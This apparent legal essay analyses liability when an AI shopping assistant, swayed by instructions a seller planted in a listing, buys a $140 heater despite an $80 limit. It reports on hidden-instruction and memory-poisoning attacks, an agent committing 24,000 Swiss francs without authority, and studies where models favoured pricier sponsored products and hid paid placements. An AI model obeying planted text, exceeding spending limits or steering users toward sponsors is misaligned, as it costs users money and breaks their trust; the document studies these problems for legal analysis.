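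The equivalent rule for debit cards is Regulation E, whose definition of an unauthorized transfer, as reproduced by Lexaris, mentions only actual authority. This looks better for a user who set an $80 limit. But the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that the protection may not apply once a consumer has given a card or payment credentials to someone else, and concludes that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. The association represents US retail banks, which would benefit from that reading, though it also calls the rules' application to AI agents uncertain.

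KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others have urged consumers to be careful about the permissions they give AI shopping assistants. The banks say customers may have to pay when an assistant they authorized misunderstands them. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the biggest US banks turn away outside AI agents that try to use a customer's login to move money. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on AI agents are unfair.

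### Chargebacks and section 75

A buyer who authorized a payment may still be able to reverse it through a chargeback, in which the buyer's bank takes the money back from the seller's bank, which then collects it from the seller. The Consumer Bankers Association says the big card networks have voluntarily given cardholders more protection than federal law requires, including chargeback rights. Network rules generally allow chargebacks when goods never arrive, or arrive defective or not as described. If the seller has disappeared, the seller's bank normally has to absorb the loss, so a chargeback can work even when the seller has no money to collect.

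Regulation Z, published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives credit card users a similar right by law. If a seller won't resolve a dispute about the goods, the cardholder can raise it against the card issuer and withhold what they still owe on that purchase. The right doesn't cover tort claims. The purchase generally has to exceed $50 and take place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home. The location requirement is awkward to apply to online shopping.

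Britain has a stronger rule. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company liable alongside the seller for breach of contract or misrepresentation. It covers items that cost between £100 and £30,000, so it would apply to a £140 heater but not an £80 one. Downes cautions that nobody yet knows whether section 75 or chargeback protects purchases made after an AI recommendation or inside an AI platform.

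That uncertainty probably matters most when the provider handles the money. Section 75 depends on a link between the card company, the buyer and the seller, and a business that handles the payment between them can break that link. If a user reads a recommendation and then pays the retailer directly by credit card, there is no obvious reason the AI's involvement should remove the protection.

### What a signed mandate proves

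A bank deciding a dispute may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that in September six banks called for an auditable record of each step from the customer's instructions to the outcome of the payment.

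GLEIF (2026), a foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can allocate liability but that there is no practical way to prove what authority someone gave an agent. GLEIF works on identity records, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The heater case only partly supports GLEIF's argument, because even if everyone agreed on what the user had asked for, it would still be unclear whether being tricked counts as a mistake.

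Signed mandates are meant to supply this proof. American Express calls its version an authenticated purchase intent, and one of its executives, quoted by Musat on the payments site The Paypers, describes it as a "structured, user-approved record" of what an agent may do. The signature proves what the user approved, but not why the assistant chose a particular heater, as the experiment against Google's payment protocol showed.

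A mandate can therefore help either side, depending on what the user signed. If it records a request for a heater under $80, it is strong evidence that the $140 order went beyond the user's permission. If the user signed for a cart with a total of $140, it helps the seller. A vague mandate may help neither side. Mastercard gives the example of an agent that takes "pants" in the British sense and orders underwear. A signed record of the word "pants" wouldn't settle whether the user or the agent made the mistake.

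American Express plans to offer compensation as well as a record. In *The next generation of commerce*, the company promises to protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error. The customer must have authorized a registered agent, and the agent must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent. If American Express counts a manipulated choice as agent error, the heater's buyer could get their money back without suing anyone. The company described this protection as a future service, and common standards are also unfinished. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, was still inviting comments on a draft framework in September, according to Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026).

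### The $60 and the $140

In version A, the heater works, but the user has overpaid by $60. If the user approved the $140 total, or bought the heater after reading a recommendation, the best remedy is probably to return it, if the shop accepts returns. If the assistant bought it on its own, the user can argue that the order exceeded the assistant's authority or that the seller caused a mistake. A mandate with an $80 limit would strengthen both arguments.

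The card rules help much less in version A. The heater matches its description, so there is no obvious ground for a chargeback. The charge probably isn't unauthorized either, because the user gave the assistant the card and received a benefit, a working heater. A user who sends the heater back unused can argue that they received no benefit, but still has to overcome the argument that the assistant had apparent authority. Even if one of the user's arguments succeeds, the user usually returns the heater and gets back the $140. To keep the heater and recover only the $60, the user would normally need a claim for damages against the seller or the provider.

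The larger loss, in version B, is considerably easier to recover than the $60 because it matters much less who authorized the purchase. A worthless heater is defective whether the user or the assistant chose it, so the user can seek a chargeback for the full $140 without proving that anyone manipulated the assistant. The user needs evidence that the heater doesn't work, such as photographs or a video, and must meet the card network's deadline. A British user who paid £140 by credit card could also claim under section 75, subject to the doubt about AI platforms.

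The user has this advantage only if the assistant paid by card. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that assistants looking for lower prices may use newer payment systems, such as those based on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), which may not offer the same protections. A seller of worthless heaters would have good reason to offer a discount for paying this way. If the assistant accepts, the user may have no bank to ask for a refund and would have to try to recover the money from the seller or the provider.

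## Can the seller who planted the manipulation be made to pay?

The seller of the $140 heater planted text in its listing to win orders from people who had asked for something else. Nobody else in the case behaved as badly, and several laws let a user, a rival seller or a regulator act against this kind of trick. But lawmakers and judges developed those laws with human readers in mind. In the heater case only the assistant read the text, which may have been just an order to choose the heater, with no factual claim.

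### Fraud and misrepresentation

To win a fraud case in the US, the user generally has to prove that the seller made a false statement about a fact that mattered to the purchase, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and meant the user to act on it. The user must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Intent should be fairly easy to prove here, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for hiding the words "choose this heater" where only software will read them.

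A false statement is harder to prove, because a command is neither true nor false. If the planted text also falsely says that the heater costs $79 or won an independent test, the user can point to that lie. Some planted instructions are written to look like messages from the user or the provider, which is arguably a lie about who is speaking. Otherwise the user would have to argue concealment, which courts can treat like a false statement when a seller actively hides something important from a buyer.

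The user also has to show that they relied on text they never saw. Courts have long dealt with lies passed on by a go-between. Under section 533 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a liar can owe damages to someone who heard the lie second-hand, if the liar expected it to reach and influence that person. This fits fairly well when the assistant only recommended the heater, because it passed on the substance of the lie and the user acted on it. But the section refers to a lie told to a "third person", so a court would have to extend it to software. If the assistant bought the heater on its own, nothing reached the user before the purchase, and the user would have to argue that the assistant relied on the lie for them.

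A user who only wants to cancel the sale has less to prove. Contract law generally lets a buyer cancel if they relied on an important false statement, even if the seller believed it was true. A user who proves fraud can usually keep the heater and recover the difference between its price and its value, which is $60 in version A and $140 in version B. A court may also award punitive damages.

### Is deceiving the assistant deceiving the buyer?

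To keep the $140, the seller has to argue that the assistant's order was the user's own act under the electronic transactions rules. The user's best reply is that a lie told to the assistant should then count as a lie told to the user. Courts already reason this way about people. A supplier who lies to a company's purchasing manager has defrauded the company, even if its owner never hears the lie.

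English law has gone some way towards accepting this. In *Renault UK v Fleetpro* (2007), a broker obtained discounts on cars through orders that carried a code for members of a pilots' union, although most of the buyers were not members. The judge saw no objection in principle to finding fraud where the false statement was made to a machine acting for the victim. Under the Fraud Act 2006, which covers criminal cases, a person can also make a false representation by submitting it to a system designed to respond to communications, with or without human involvement. However, it is harder to say which statement produced the result when the machine is a language model, because its output depends on a whole page of text, whereas Renault's computer applied a fixed rule to a code.

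In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (2026), the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher point out that false advertising law, disclosure rules and trademark law all assume that a person is deliberating somewhere in the transaction, which may no longer be true when an AI agent shops. A seller could take this further and reply that deception means creating a false belief, that software has no beliefs, and that the user had no beliefs about this heater. The comparison with a purchasing manager is also imperfect because, as Riedl and Desai explain, a human agent agrees to act under someone else's control and software does not.

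I would expect the user's argument to prevail over the reply when the planted text contains a false fact.

The seller wrote that text to influence software, so it is in a poor position to argue that software has no beliefs. If courts accepted that argument, sellers could lie freely to anyone who delegated their shopping. The argument is stronger when the text is only a command, such as "choose this heater," because a human shopper would read that as a sales pitch, and nobody would call it fraud.

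### Consumer statutes and the fake reviews rule

Every US state has a consumer protection statute, and these are usually easier to use than fraud law. They typically require a material misrepresentation that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer (Dickinson, 2026, *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*). The buyer often doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive, and some states don't require proof that the buyer relied on the misrepresentation. In New York, a successful buyer recovers the actual loss or $50, whichever is greater. If the seller acted wilfully, the court can triple the loss, up to $1,000, and it can also make the seller pay the buyer's legal fees. The $60 loss in version A could become $180 plus those fees.

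Courts apply the reasonable consumer test to a particular statement, as Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* explains. No consumer saw the planted text, so the user would do better to point to the assistant's recommendation. A reasonable person who reads that a heater is the best match will assume that the assistant compared the options fairly, and the seller secretly prevented a fair comparison. If the assistant bought the heater without explanation, the user has no such statement to cite. Many states also ban unfair practices, even when they involve no false statement.

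Lauren Willis, a professor at Loyola Law School, told Bloomberg Law that advertisers can now divide consumers into small groups and deceive each in a slightly different way. AI assistants may make this worse, because two people who ask for the same heater can get differently worded answers. That would make it harder for buyers to sue together over one misleading statement.

Fake reviews are easier to deal with. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, issued in 2024, bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews and testimonials. A review is fake if, for example, the supposed customer doesn't exist or never used the product. The invented valve-hose testimonial in the experiment by Yu and colleagues would fit that description if a seller published it.

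The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone believed a fake review, so it usually matters little whether a person or a machine read it. Hidden testimonials are a possible exception. The rule defines a testimonial as a message that consumers are likely to believe reflects a customer's experience, and a seller who hid one in a page's metadata could argue that consumers would never see it. A bare instruction to an assistant is not a review, so the rule doesn't cover it.

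The FTC confirms in its guidance for businesses that buyers can't sue under the rule. The agency can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation from businesses that knew they were breaking the rule, but it may start with a warning letter. The *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives the recipient five business days to name the person in charge and describe how the business will comply.

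### Suits by competitors

The company that makes the $80 heater may have more reason to sue than the user, because it could have lost thousands of sales. Section 43(a)(1)(B) of the federal Lanham Act lets competitors, but not consumers, sue over false advertising. The competitor must show that the seller made a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising, that the statement deceived or tended to deceive a substantial part of its audience, and that it was likely to influence purchases. It must also show harm to its own sales or reputation.

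Competitors often use consumer surveys to prove deception, but a survey helps little when no consumer has seen the text. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), a court can presume deception without a survey if the claim is literally false. It can also order the seller to stop before the case ends, which may help a competitor more than damages years later. A planted claim that the heater won a test it never entered could qualify for the presumption, but an instruction to choose the heater could not, because it isn't a statement of fact.

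US courts faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when websites put rivals' brand names in metatags, which search engines read but visitors don't normally see. In *Brookfield v West Coast Entertainment* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that this could infringe a trademark by diverting people who were looking for the rival. The case was about brand names, and the diverted people did see the website they reached, but it suggests that a court may care more about the diversion of customers than about who read the hidden text.

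A pending case over litter boxes is closer to false advertising. Kelley Drye's *Cat Fight Ends Up in Court* describes Meowant's suit against its rival PetPivot, which allegedly hired two TikTok influencers to post fake review videos about Meowant's products. Meowant claims false advertising, defamation and interference with its business, and wants the defendants' profits as well as damages. These are only allegations, and the videos were aimed at people rather than AI assistants. But a heater company could bring similar claims if a rival planted false reviews that led assistants to rate its product lower. Any damages would go to the company, not to the people who bought the wrong heater.

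### Where optimisation becomes deception

Sellers have long edited their pages to rank higher in search engines. Marketers call the equivalent for AI systems generative engine optimisation, or GEO, and much of it is harmless. A seller that publishes accurate data on a heater's wattage, price and safety certificates in a format that software can easily read is helping the user and clearly acting lawfully. The competition-law scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) take the same view under Chinese law in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, and add that repeating true information doesn't make it unlawful.

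One-sided but true copy is also generally lawful. A seller can praise a heater's quick warm-up and leave out the noise. But US law can treat a half-truth as deceptive if the omission leaves a false impression, and it is unsettled whether a seller must allow for the fact that a model may not discount sales talk as people do. 陈 and 朱 leave open a similar case, in which a company floods many websites with selected claims, none of them clearly false.

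Software that detects manipulation can't settle which sales text is unlawful. Yu and colleagues' system gives a low score to a single safety certificate and a high score to text that leads the model step by step to a verdict. Its main persuasion check is designed to ignore whether a claim is true, so it could flag a lawful advertisement and pass a plainly worded lie.

A hidden instruction to rank a product first is probably unlawful in many states as an unfair practice, but it is unsettled whether it also counts as deception. Deception law mostly concerns assertions, and the instruction isn't one, but the seller hid it from the user, the one person who could have objected. If the seller also makes a false claim about the product, the case for deception is much clearer.

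An instruction planted in an assistant's memory can be the clearest violation, depending on how it got there. The summary buttons that Microsoft found, for example, mislead a person about what a click will do, so the user doesn't need to argue that a machine can be deceived. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that keeps showing people advertisements they never knowingly agreed to. In 2006, Zango agreed to give up $3 million to settle FTC charges that it had installed adware without proper consent. A buyer seeking damages would still have to connect the planted instruction to a particular purchase.

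### Could planting an instruction count as hacking?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, mainly punishes people who get into a computer without permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared permission to a gate that is either up or down. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student article in the Cornell Policy Review, that a seller who plants text never goes through a gate. The seller puts the text on its own page, and the assistant reads it with the user's permission. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit viewed the user as the one who gains access, which also makes it hard to say that the seller accessed anything.

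Khanna compares planted instructions with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the site carries them out. The legal scholar Orin Kerr considers SQL injection unauthorized access. Both exploit software that treats data as commands. But the SQL attacker sends the command to the victim's computer, while the heater's seller waits for the assistant to fetch the planted instruction.

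Another part of the act punishes anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and intentionally causes damage. Khanna doubts whether ordinary language in a web page qualifies, and whether the seller causes the transmission when the assistant decides what to read. The memory links fit this provision somewhat better, because they send a command to the user's assistant and change stored data. For the provision to apply, a court would still have to treat an unwanted memory as damage.

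Even a favourable answer would rarely help the heater's buyer. A private plaintiff usually needs at least $5,000 in losses within a year, and the losses that count are mainly the costs of investigating and repairing computer systems. The provider could reach that figure much more easily than the buyer. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may suit prosecutors better, since it also covers unauthorised acts intended to make data less reliable.

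### Enforcement so far

The clearest enforcement has been in China. Cheng (2026) reports in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that an annual consumer rights broadcast on 15 March 2026 exposed companies that fabricated promotional content to influence AI answers. Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Regulating AI Marketing in China* describes the broadcast as a sign of new attention from regulators. Voluntary industry standards now cover manipulation, pricing and contracts with generative engine optimization (GEO) firms, according to Pentzek's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (2026).

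In June, a Beijing regulator fined the GEO firm Baifu 50,000 yuan, or about $7,400. 每日经济新闻's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026) reports that Baifu had invented a score of 99.6 and a 49% market share, then spread the figures across several websites to raise its position in AI search. Its contracts promised clients top-three or top-five positions in AI results, and it didn't check whether the articles it placed for them were true. The fine also covered other misconduct, including six fake award plaques on the office wall, so it doesn't show what the fine for the AI manipulation alone would have been.

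IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports a second case, more narrowly about AI answers, in which Shenzhen's regulator fined a small GEO firm the same amount. The firm had probed AI models to learn what they tend to cite, then posted invented industry scores on social media. The regulator treated this as false publicity. 陈 and 朱 explain that in false publicity cases, a regulator doesn't necessarily have to prove that an AI system cited the claim or that any buyer was deceived. A regulator that alleges technical interference with an AI service has to prove more, and a single bad answer is not enough.

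A court in Hangzhou has also ordered two companies to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for the harm their AI tool for writing fake recommendation posts did to its business. eHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) reports that the court found the companies had not taken reasonable care in how they ran the tool or in the purpose it served.

Outside China, no lawsuit by a buyer or competitor over planted AI recommendations appears to have become public by early December 2026. Troutman Pepper Locke counts 13 FTC cases about "AI washing", but those concern companies that exaggerated what their own AI could do.

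### Why winning may be worth little

The heater's buyer first has to find the seller, who may be known only by a marketplace account name. Since 2023 the INFORM Consumers Act has required US marketplaces to verify the identity of sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over a year. That helps the buyer name a defendant but not collect the money. If the seller is abroad, the buyer may need a foreign court to enforce the judgment, and by then the seller may have closed and reopened under another name. Few people would attempt this to recover $60, or even $140.

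A user can sometimes get money back from the manipulator. The companies in Microsoft's study were real businesses, and a company with a reputation to protect may refund a customer just to avoid publicity. But a seller of working heaters is more likely to have such a reputation than a seller of worthless or dangerous ones, so the user may find it easiest to recover money in version A, where the loss is smallest.

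The seller can also delete the planted text within minutes of a complaint. 陈 and 朱 point out that copies may survive on other websites and in caches, where they can keep misleading AI systems. Those copies may also be the best evidence left for a user who sues. 陈 and 朱 want sellers and GEO firms to record what they publish, where and when, but a dishonest seller has little reason to do so.

Buyers could combine their claims, but they would still have trouble proving causation. Suppose 100,000 people bought the $140 heater through an assistant, and reruns show that 83% of those purchases were due to the planted text. The total loss is about $5 million, which is enough to interest a lawyer. But nobody could tell from the reruns which 17,000 people would have bought the heater anyway, and US courts are often reluctant to approve a class action that includes many uninjured people.

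The marketer who wrote the text may be a better target than the seller. 陈 and 朱 think a merchant who orders false claims, or knowingly tolerates them, should usually bear the main responsibility, but a GEO firm that invents the data can be liable too. US law similarly allows claims against people who knowingly help with a fraud. A marketing firm with an office and a list of clients is easier to find than an anonymous marketplace account. If the user can't reach the marketer either, and the bank won't reverse the payment, the assistant's provider may be the only party left able to pay.

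## Does the provider owe the user care and loyalty?

The provider's terms of service probably disclaim responsibility for bad purchases, so a user seeking compensation has to rely on a duty outside those terms. Negligence law may require the provider to take reasonable care. Some scholars and lawmakers also want providers to owe their users a duty of loyalty, as lawyers do to their clients.

### Duty and breach

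The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that people in California are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Other states have similar rules. The provider could argue that the seller was the wrongdoer, and that US law rarely requires anyone to protect a person from someone else's wrongdoing. The user could reply that the provider helped create the risk by building software that reads sellers' text, sometimes follows instructions in it, and spends the user's money. A business whose own activity exposes people to physical danger usually owes them reasonable care, so the user would probably win this point in version C, where the heater catches fire.

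The user then has to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, courts may look at how a company tested an agent, monitored its output, kept people involved and responded to incidents. The firm expects the standard to change quickly, so a design that seems reasonable today could look negligent once better practices become common.

Judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Under a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose planted text causes one bad purchase in 10,000, and each bad purchase loses the user $60. The expected loss is 0.6 cents per purchase. A price check costs almost nothing, so leaving it out looks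 careless. A filter that makes ten extra model calls at a tenth of a cent each costs one cent per purchase, more than it saves. But if one in 500 of those bad purchases also causes a $40,000 fire, the expected loss rises to 1.4 cents, and the filter is worth its cost.

The user can also point to what other developers have achieved. In the test that Manic described, one of the nine models never bought the fake deal, although resisting a fake deal is not the same as resisting a planted instruction. Approval steps are clearly feasible too, since the coding agents Claude Code and Codex already ask for permission before certain technically risky actions, such as running commands (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). A provider would struggle to explain why its assistant needs permission to run a command but not to exceed a spending limit.

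### When the manipulator breaks the chain

The user has to show that reasonable care would have prevented the purchase. The user also has to show proximate cause, meaning that the harm is closely enough connected to the provider's carelessness. The provider would argue that the seller's trick was a superseding cause, a later act so important that it relieves the earlier careless party of liability.

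A third party's deliberate wrongdoing can relieve a defendant of liability, but it usually doesn't when the risk of that wrongdoing is the reason the defendant had to take care. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a Washington landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a shared hallway. The landlord knew about earlier crimes in the building and had let security decline. The intruder's crime did not excuse the landlord, because the risk of such crimes was the reason to secure the building.

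The risk of planted text is likewise the reason to protect an assistant against it, and ordinary hidden instructions are now easy to foresee. Yao accepts that AI failures can be foreseeable as a class even when nobody could predict a particular failure, but thinks this helps establish a duty without settling how to divide the fault.

The provider's stronger argument is that courts generally hold a careless party liable only for the kinds of harm that made its conduct careless. A price check protects users from overspending, not from fires, and an $80 heater could also have caught fire. So the missing price check, the user's best evidence of carelessness, may not be enough to establish liability in version C. The user would do better to rely on the missing filter and argue that sellers who use hidden instructions are more likely to sell dangerous goods. That is plausible, but nobody seems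 to have measured whether their products are worse.

### The economic loss rule

In versions A and B the user has lost only money, and negligence law mostly doesn't cover purely financial loss. Courts worry that liability for every careless act that costs someone money would have no clear limit. They also prefer to leave financial risks to contracts, where people can agree who bears them and at what price. The second reason is weaker for consumers, who can't negotiate a provider's terms.

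The rule is especially hard to avoid when the two sides have a contract. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), California's Supreme Court refused to let a borrower sue a bank for carelessly handling requests to change a mortgage, because the loss was financial and arose from their contract. A provider could make the same argument in versions A and B, but not about the injury and property damage in version C. Courts are also less willing to enforce a disclaimer against an injured person.

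Negligent misrepresentation offers a way around the rule because it covers purely financial loss. According to Yao, the user must prove that the provider supplied false information in the course of business to guide someone else, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss to a person who justifiably relied on the information. Suppose the assistant had recommended the heater in version B and told the user that it warms a large room. That statement was false, since the heater is worthless, and the user bought the heater because of it.

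The claim is weaker in version A. The user saw the $140 price before buying, and a court might treat "this is the best heater for you" as an opinion. If the assistant bought the heater without saying anything, the user has no statement to rely on. US courts also disagree about how widely the claim applies. Some limit it to businesses that supply information professionally, which might well include a provider. The usual formulation also refers to guidance in "business transactions", which may not include buying a heater for the bedroom.

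### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought full-fare tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

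The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, holding that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also held that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. The same measure would give the heater's buyer $60 in version A, if the heater is worth $80, and $140 in version B.

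The heater case differs from Air Canada's mainly because the airline's chatbot gave information about the airline's own fares. Air Canada set the policy, knew the right answer and could have corrected the chatbot. A shopping assistant's provider usually passes on claims about other companies' products, and it can't test every heater. Also, nobody manipulated Air Canada's chatbot. A provider might therefore be able to show that it took reasonable care and was still fooled.

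A provider would also be more likely than Air Canada to produce its contract. Air Canada relied on its terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so the decision doesn't show whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked. US courts don't have to follow the ruling, although they would probably agree that a company can't avoid liability by blaming the software it runs.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

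California has put a similar principle into a statute. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. When it analysed the bill, the state's Senate Judiciary Committee found no examples of a defendant winning with that argument, so the statute mostly bars a defence that wasn't working.

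TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would also exclude evidence about who else was at fault. In September 2025 the California Legislature amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. The final text, published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets a defendant present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

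Those exceptions preserve most of the arguments that the provider in the heater case would want to make. Its best defence is that a dishonest seller tricked the assistant, and AB 316 still allows that defence. The user still has to prove every element of negligence, and the statute doesn't remove the economic loss rule. AB 316 probably helps users more when an assistant makes an ordinary mistake, because the provider then has no outside wrongdoer to blame.

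### Who planned the purchase?

Yao's *Acting with AI* proposes that courts allocate fault based on how the person and the AI system divided the planning. In pure tool use, the person controls each step, as with a calculator, and ordinary product law applies. In collaborative planning, the person sets a goal and the system chooses how to reach it, or the system recommends an action and the person takes it. In autonomous drift, the system departs from any plan the person endorsed.

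One of Yao's four test cases resembles the heater purchase. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend.

Yao compares the user in such a case to someone who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. On this view, the companies behind the agent may be responsible for the sponsorship if they let the agent commit to large payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. The user would share responsibility if they knowingly gave the agent broad authority to pay.

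To classify a harmful step, a court would look for the answers to four questions in the log of what the user and the system did. Applied to a heater that the assistant bought on its own, they give mixed results:

| Yao's question | The heater |
|---|---|
| Did the user set an overall goal? | Yes, to buy a space heater under $80 |
| Do the assistant's steps connect that goal to the harmful act? | Partly: it searched for heaters and ordered one, but a planted instruction determined which |
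| Was the act within the permissions the user gave? | No, if they included the $80 limit; less clear if the user only mentioned it in a chat |
| Did the assistant cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? | Perhaps: the order created a contract, but $140 is a small sum |

The second answer matters most. A court could treat the $140 order as an unauthorized way of pursuing the user's goal. That would make it collaborative planning, like the Davos case, and liability would depend on whether the provider should have added a spending cap. If the court instead decided that the planted instruction had replaced the user's goal with the seller's, the order would be autonomous drift, and Yao would hold the developer strictly liable. The first view seems to fit Yao's rules better, because the assistant was still buying a heater. But none of the four test cases involves an outsider who plants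 instructions, and it is unclear how the framework would apply to one.

If the assistant only recommended the heater, Yao would ask whether the user had enough information to question the advice. If the provider shows that a performance claim comes from the seller's listing, the user has some reason to doubt it. Yao bases this approach on cases about professionals, such as lawyers who should check their citations, but a court would probably expect less checking from someone buying a heater.

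Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers. An agent should get confirmation before high-risk actions, show its sources and uncertainty, check during a task that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If the logs are missing or incomplete, a court could hold that against the company that controlled them. Similarly, when Air Canada offered no evidence of the correct fare, the tribunal in *Moffatt* accepted Moffatt's figure.

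This standard lets a court check whether a feature exists without having to judge a model's reasoning. But an assistant that asks for approval before every purchase saves the user little work, and Yao concedes that people may get used to approving whatever appears. The framework also helps decide who was at fault but not which losses can be recovered, so the user in version A would still face the economic loss rule.

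### What a human buying agent owes

Under US agency law, someone who agrees to act for another person, called the principal, must follow instructions, take reasonable care, pass on important information and be loyal. An agent who breaks these duties can owe the principal money even when the loss is purely financial. A human shopper fooled by a hidden note into paying $140 would have exceeded the $80 limit and probably been careless, but not disloyal, because the shopper gained nothing from the mistake.

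The duty of loyalty governs how the agent handles the principal's opportunities. Riedl and Desai describe an agent with $10,000 to spend on 100 widgets who finds them for $9,000. The agent can't charge the principal $10,000 and keep the difference, even though the principal was willing to pay that much. A principal can't list every such temptation in advance, so the duty covers what the instructions leave out.

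An AI assistant isn't an agent in the legal sense, because software can't agree to act for anyone. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas the user and the companies that train, host and build an assistant all shape its behaviour.

Stern and Greenwood's suggestion that the provider might be the user's agent avoids the problem of software's legal status. But in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) think courts are unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on providers under existing law, because a principal must have direct control over an agent.

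One US case shows that courts may be somewhat flexible about who counts as an agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, acted as an agent of the employers that used it. But the court was not considering whether Workday owed its customers loyalty.

### The loyalty problem

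Riedl and Desai use the term "agentic loyalty problem" for the possibility that an assistant may serve the company that deploys it instead of the user. A provider can easily bring this about, because it can give the model standing instructions that the user never sees, and developers train models to put those instructions ahead of the user's request. OpenAI's published rules for its models from February 2025 set out such an order of priority. A provider can use this priority to keep an assistant safe, but also to tell it to favour certain sellers.

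An assistant's bias can come from its training rather than from a payment. Riedl and Desai imagine an assistant that learned in training to value opposing animal cruelty, and so passes over the cheapest phonograph because another seller has promised to oppose it. Although the user gets a phonograph within budget and has no reason to complain, Riedl and Desai count this as disloyal because the user lost a better deal without agreeing to it. They want developers to train assistants to be loyal to the user within the law.

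The provider in the heater case took no money from the seller, so its failure is mainly one of care. But it could have a conflict of interest even without a deal with that seller. If it earned a 3% commission on every purchase, it would get $4.20 from the $140 heater and $2.40 from an $80 one. It might then be less willing to pay for a filter that steers users back to the cheaper heater.

### Advertising inside assistants

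OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and that it would label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence the answers. Amazon tells users less about Alexa for Shopping. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, users don't learn how the assistant weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether its recommendations put their interests ahead of Amazon's profit margins and advertising relationships. The US has no standard way for providers to disclose such conflicts, although failing to disclose a paid recommendation may count as deception under consumer protection law.

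A label may not be enough if payments also affect the answer. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) describes a University of Washington and Princeton study of how models behave when their operator has an advertising interest. In most cases the models favoured a more expensive sponsored product, even over an identical one at half the price. They also failed to disclose paid placements. The study does not show how often companies give real shopping assistants such incentives.

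Users can sometimes defeat the steering easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduced four experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models, and a short added request from the user removed the effect in all of them. It identifies harmful sponsored products as an exception that still needs attention from policymakers. A user who doesn't suspect steering also has no reason to add the request.

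Owens and Law, of the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, also cite Walmart, whose chief executive told investors in April that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. Sparky may not have caused the extra spending, because people with more to buy may be more likely to use it. But the statement shows that Walmart sees higher spending as a success, while a user who asked for a heater under $80 would not.

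### The case for a fiduciary duty

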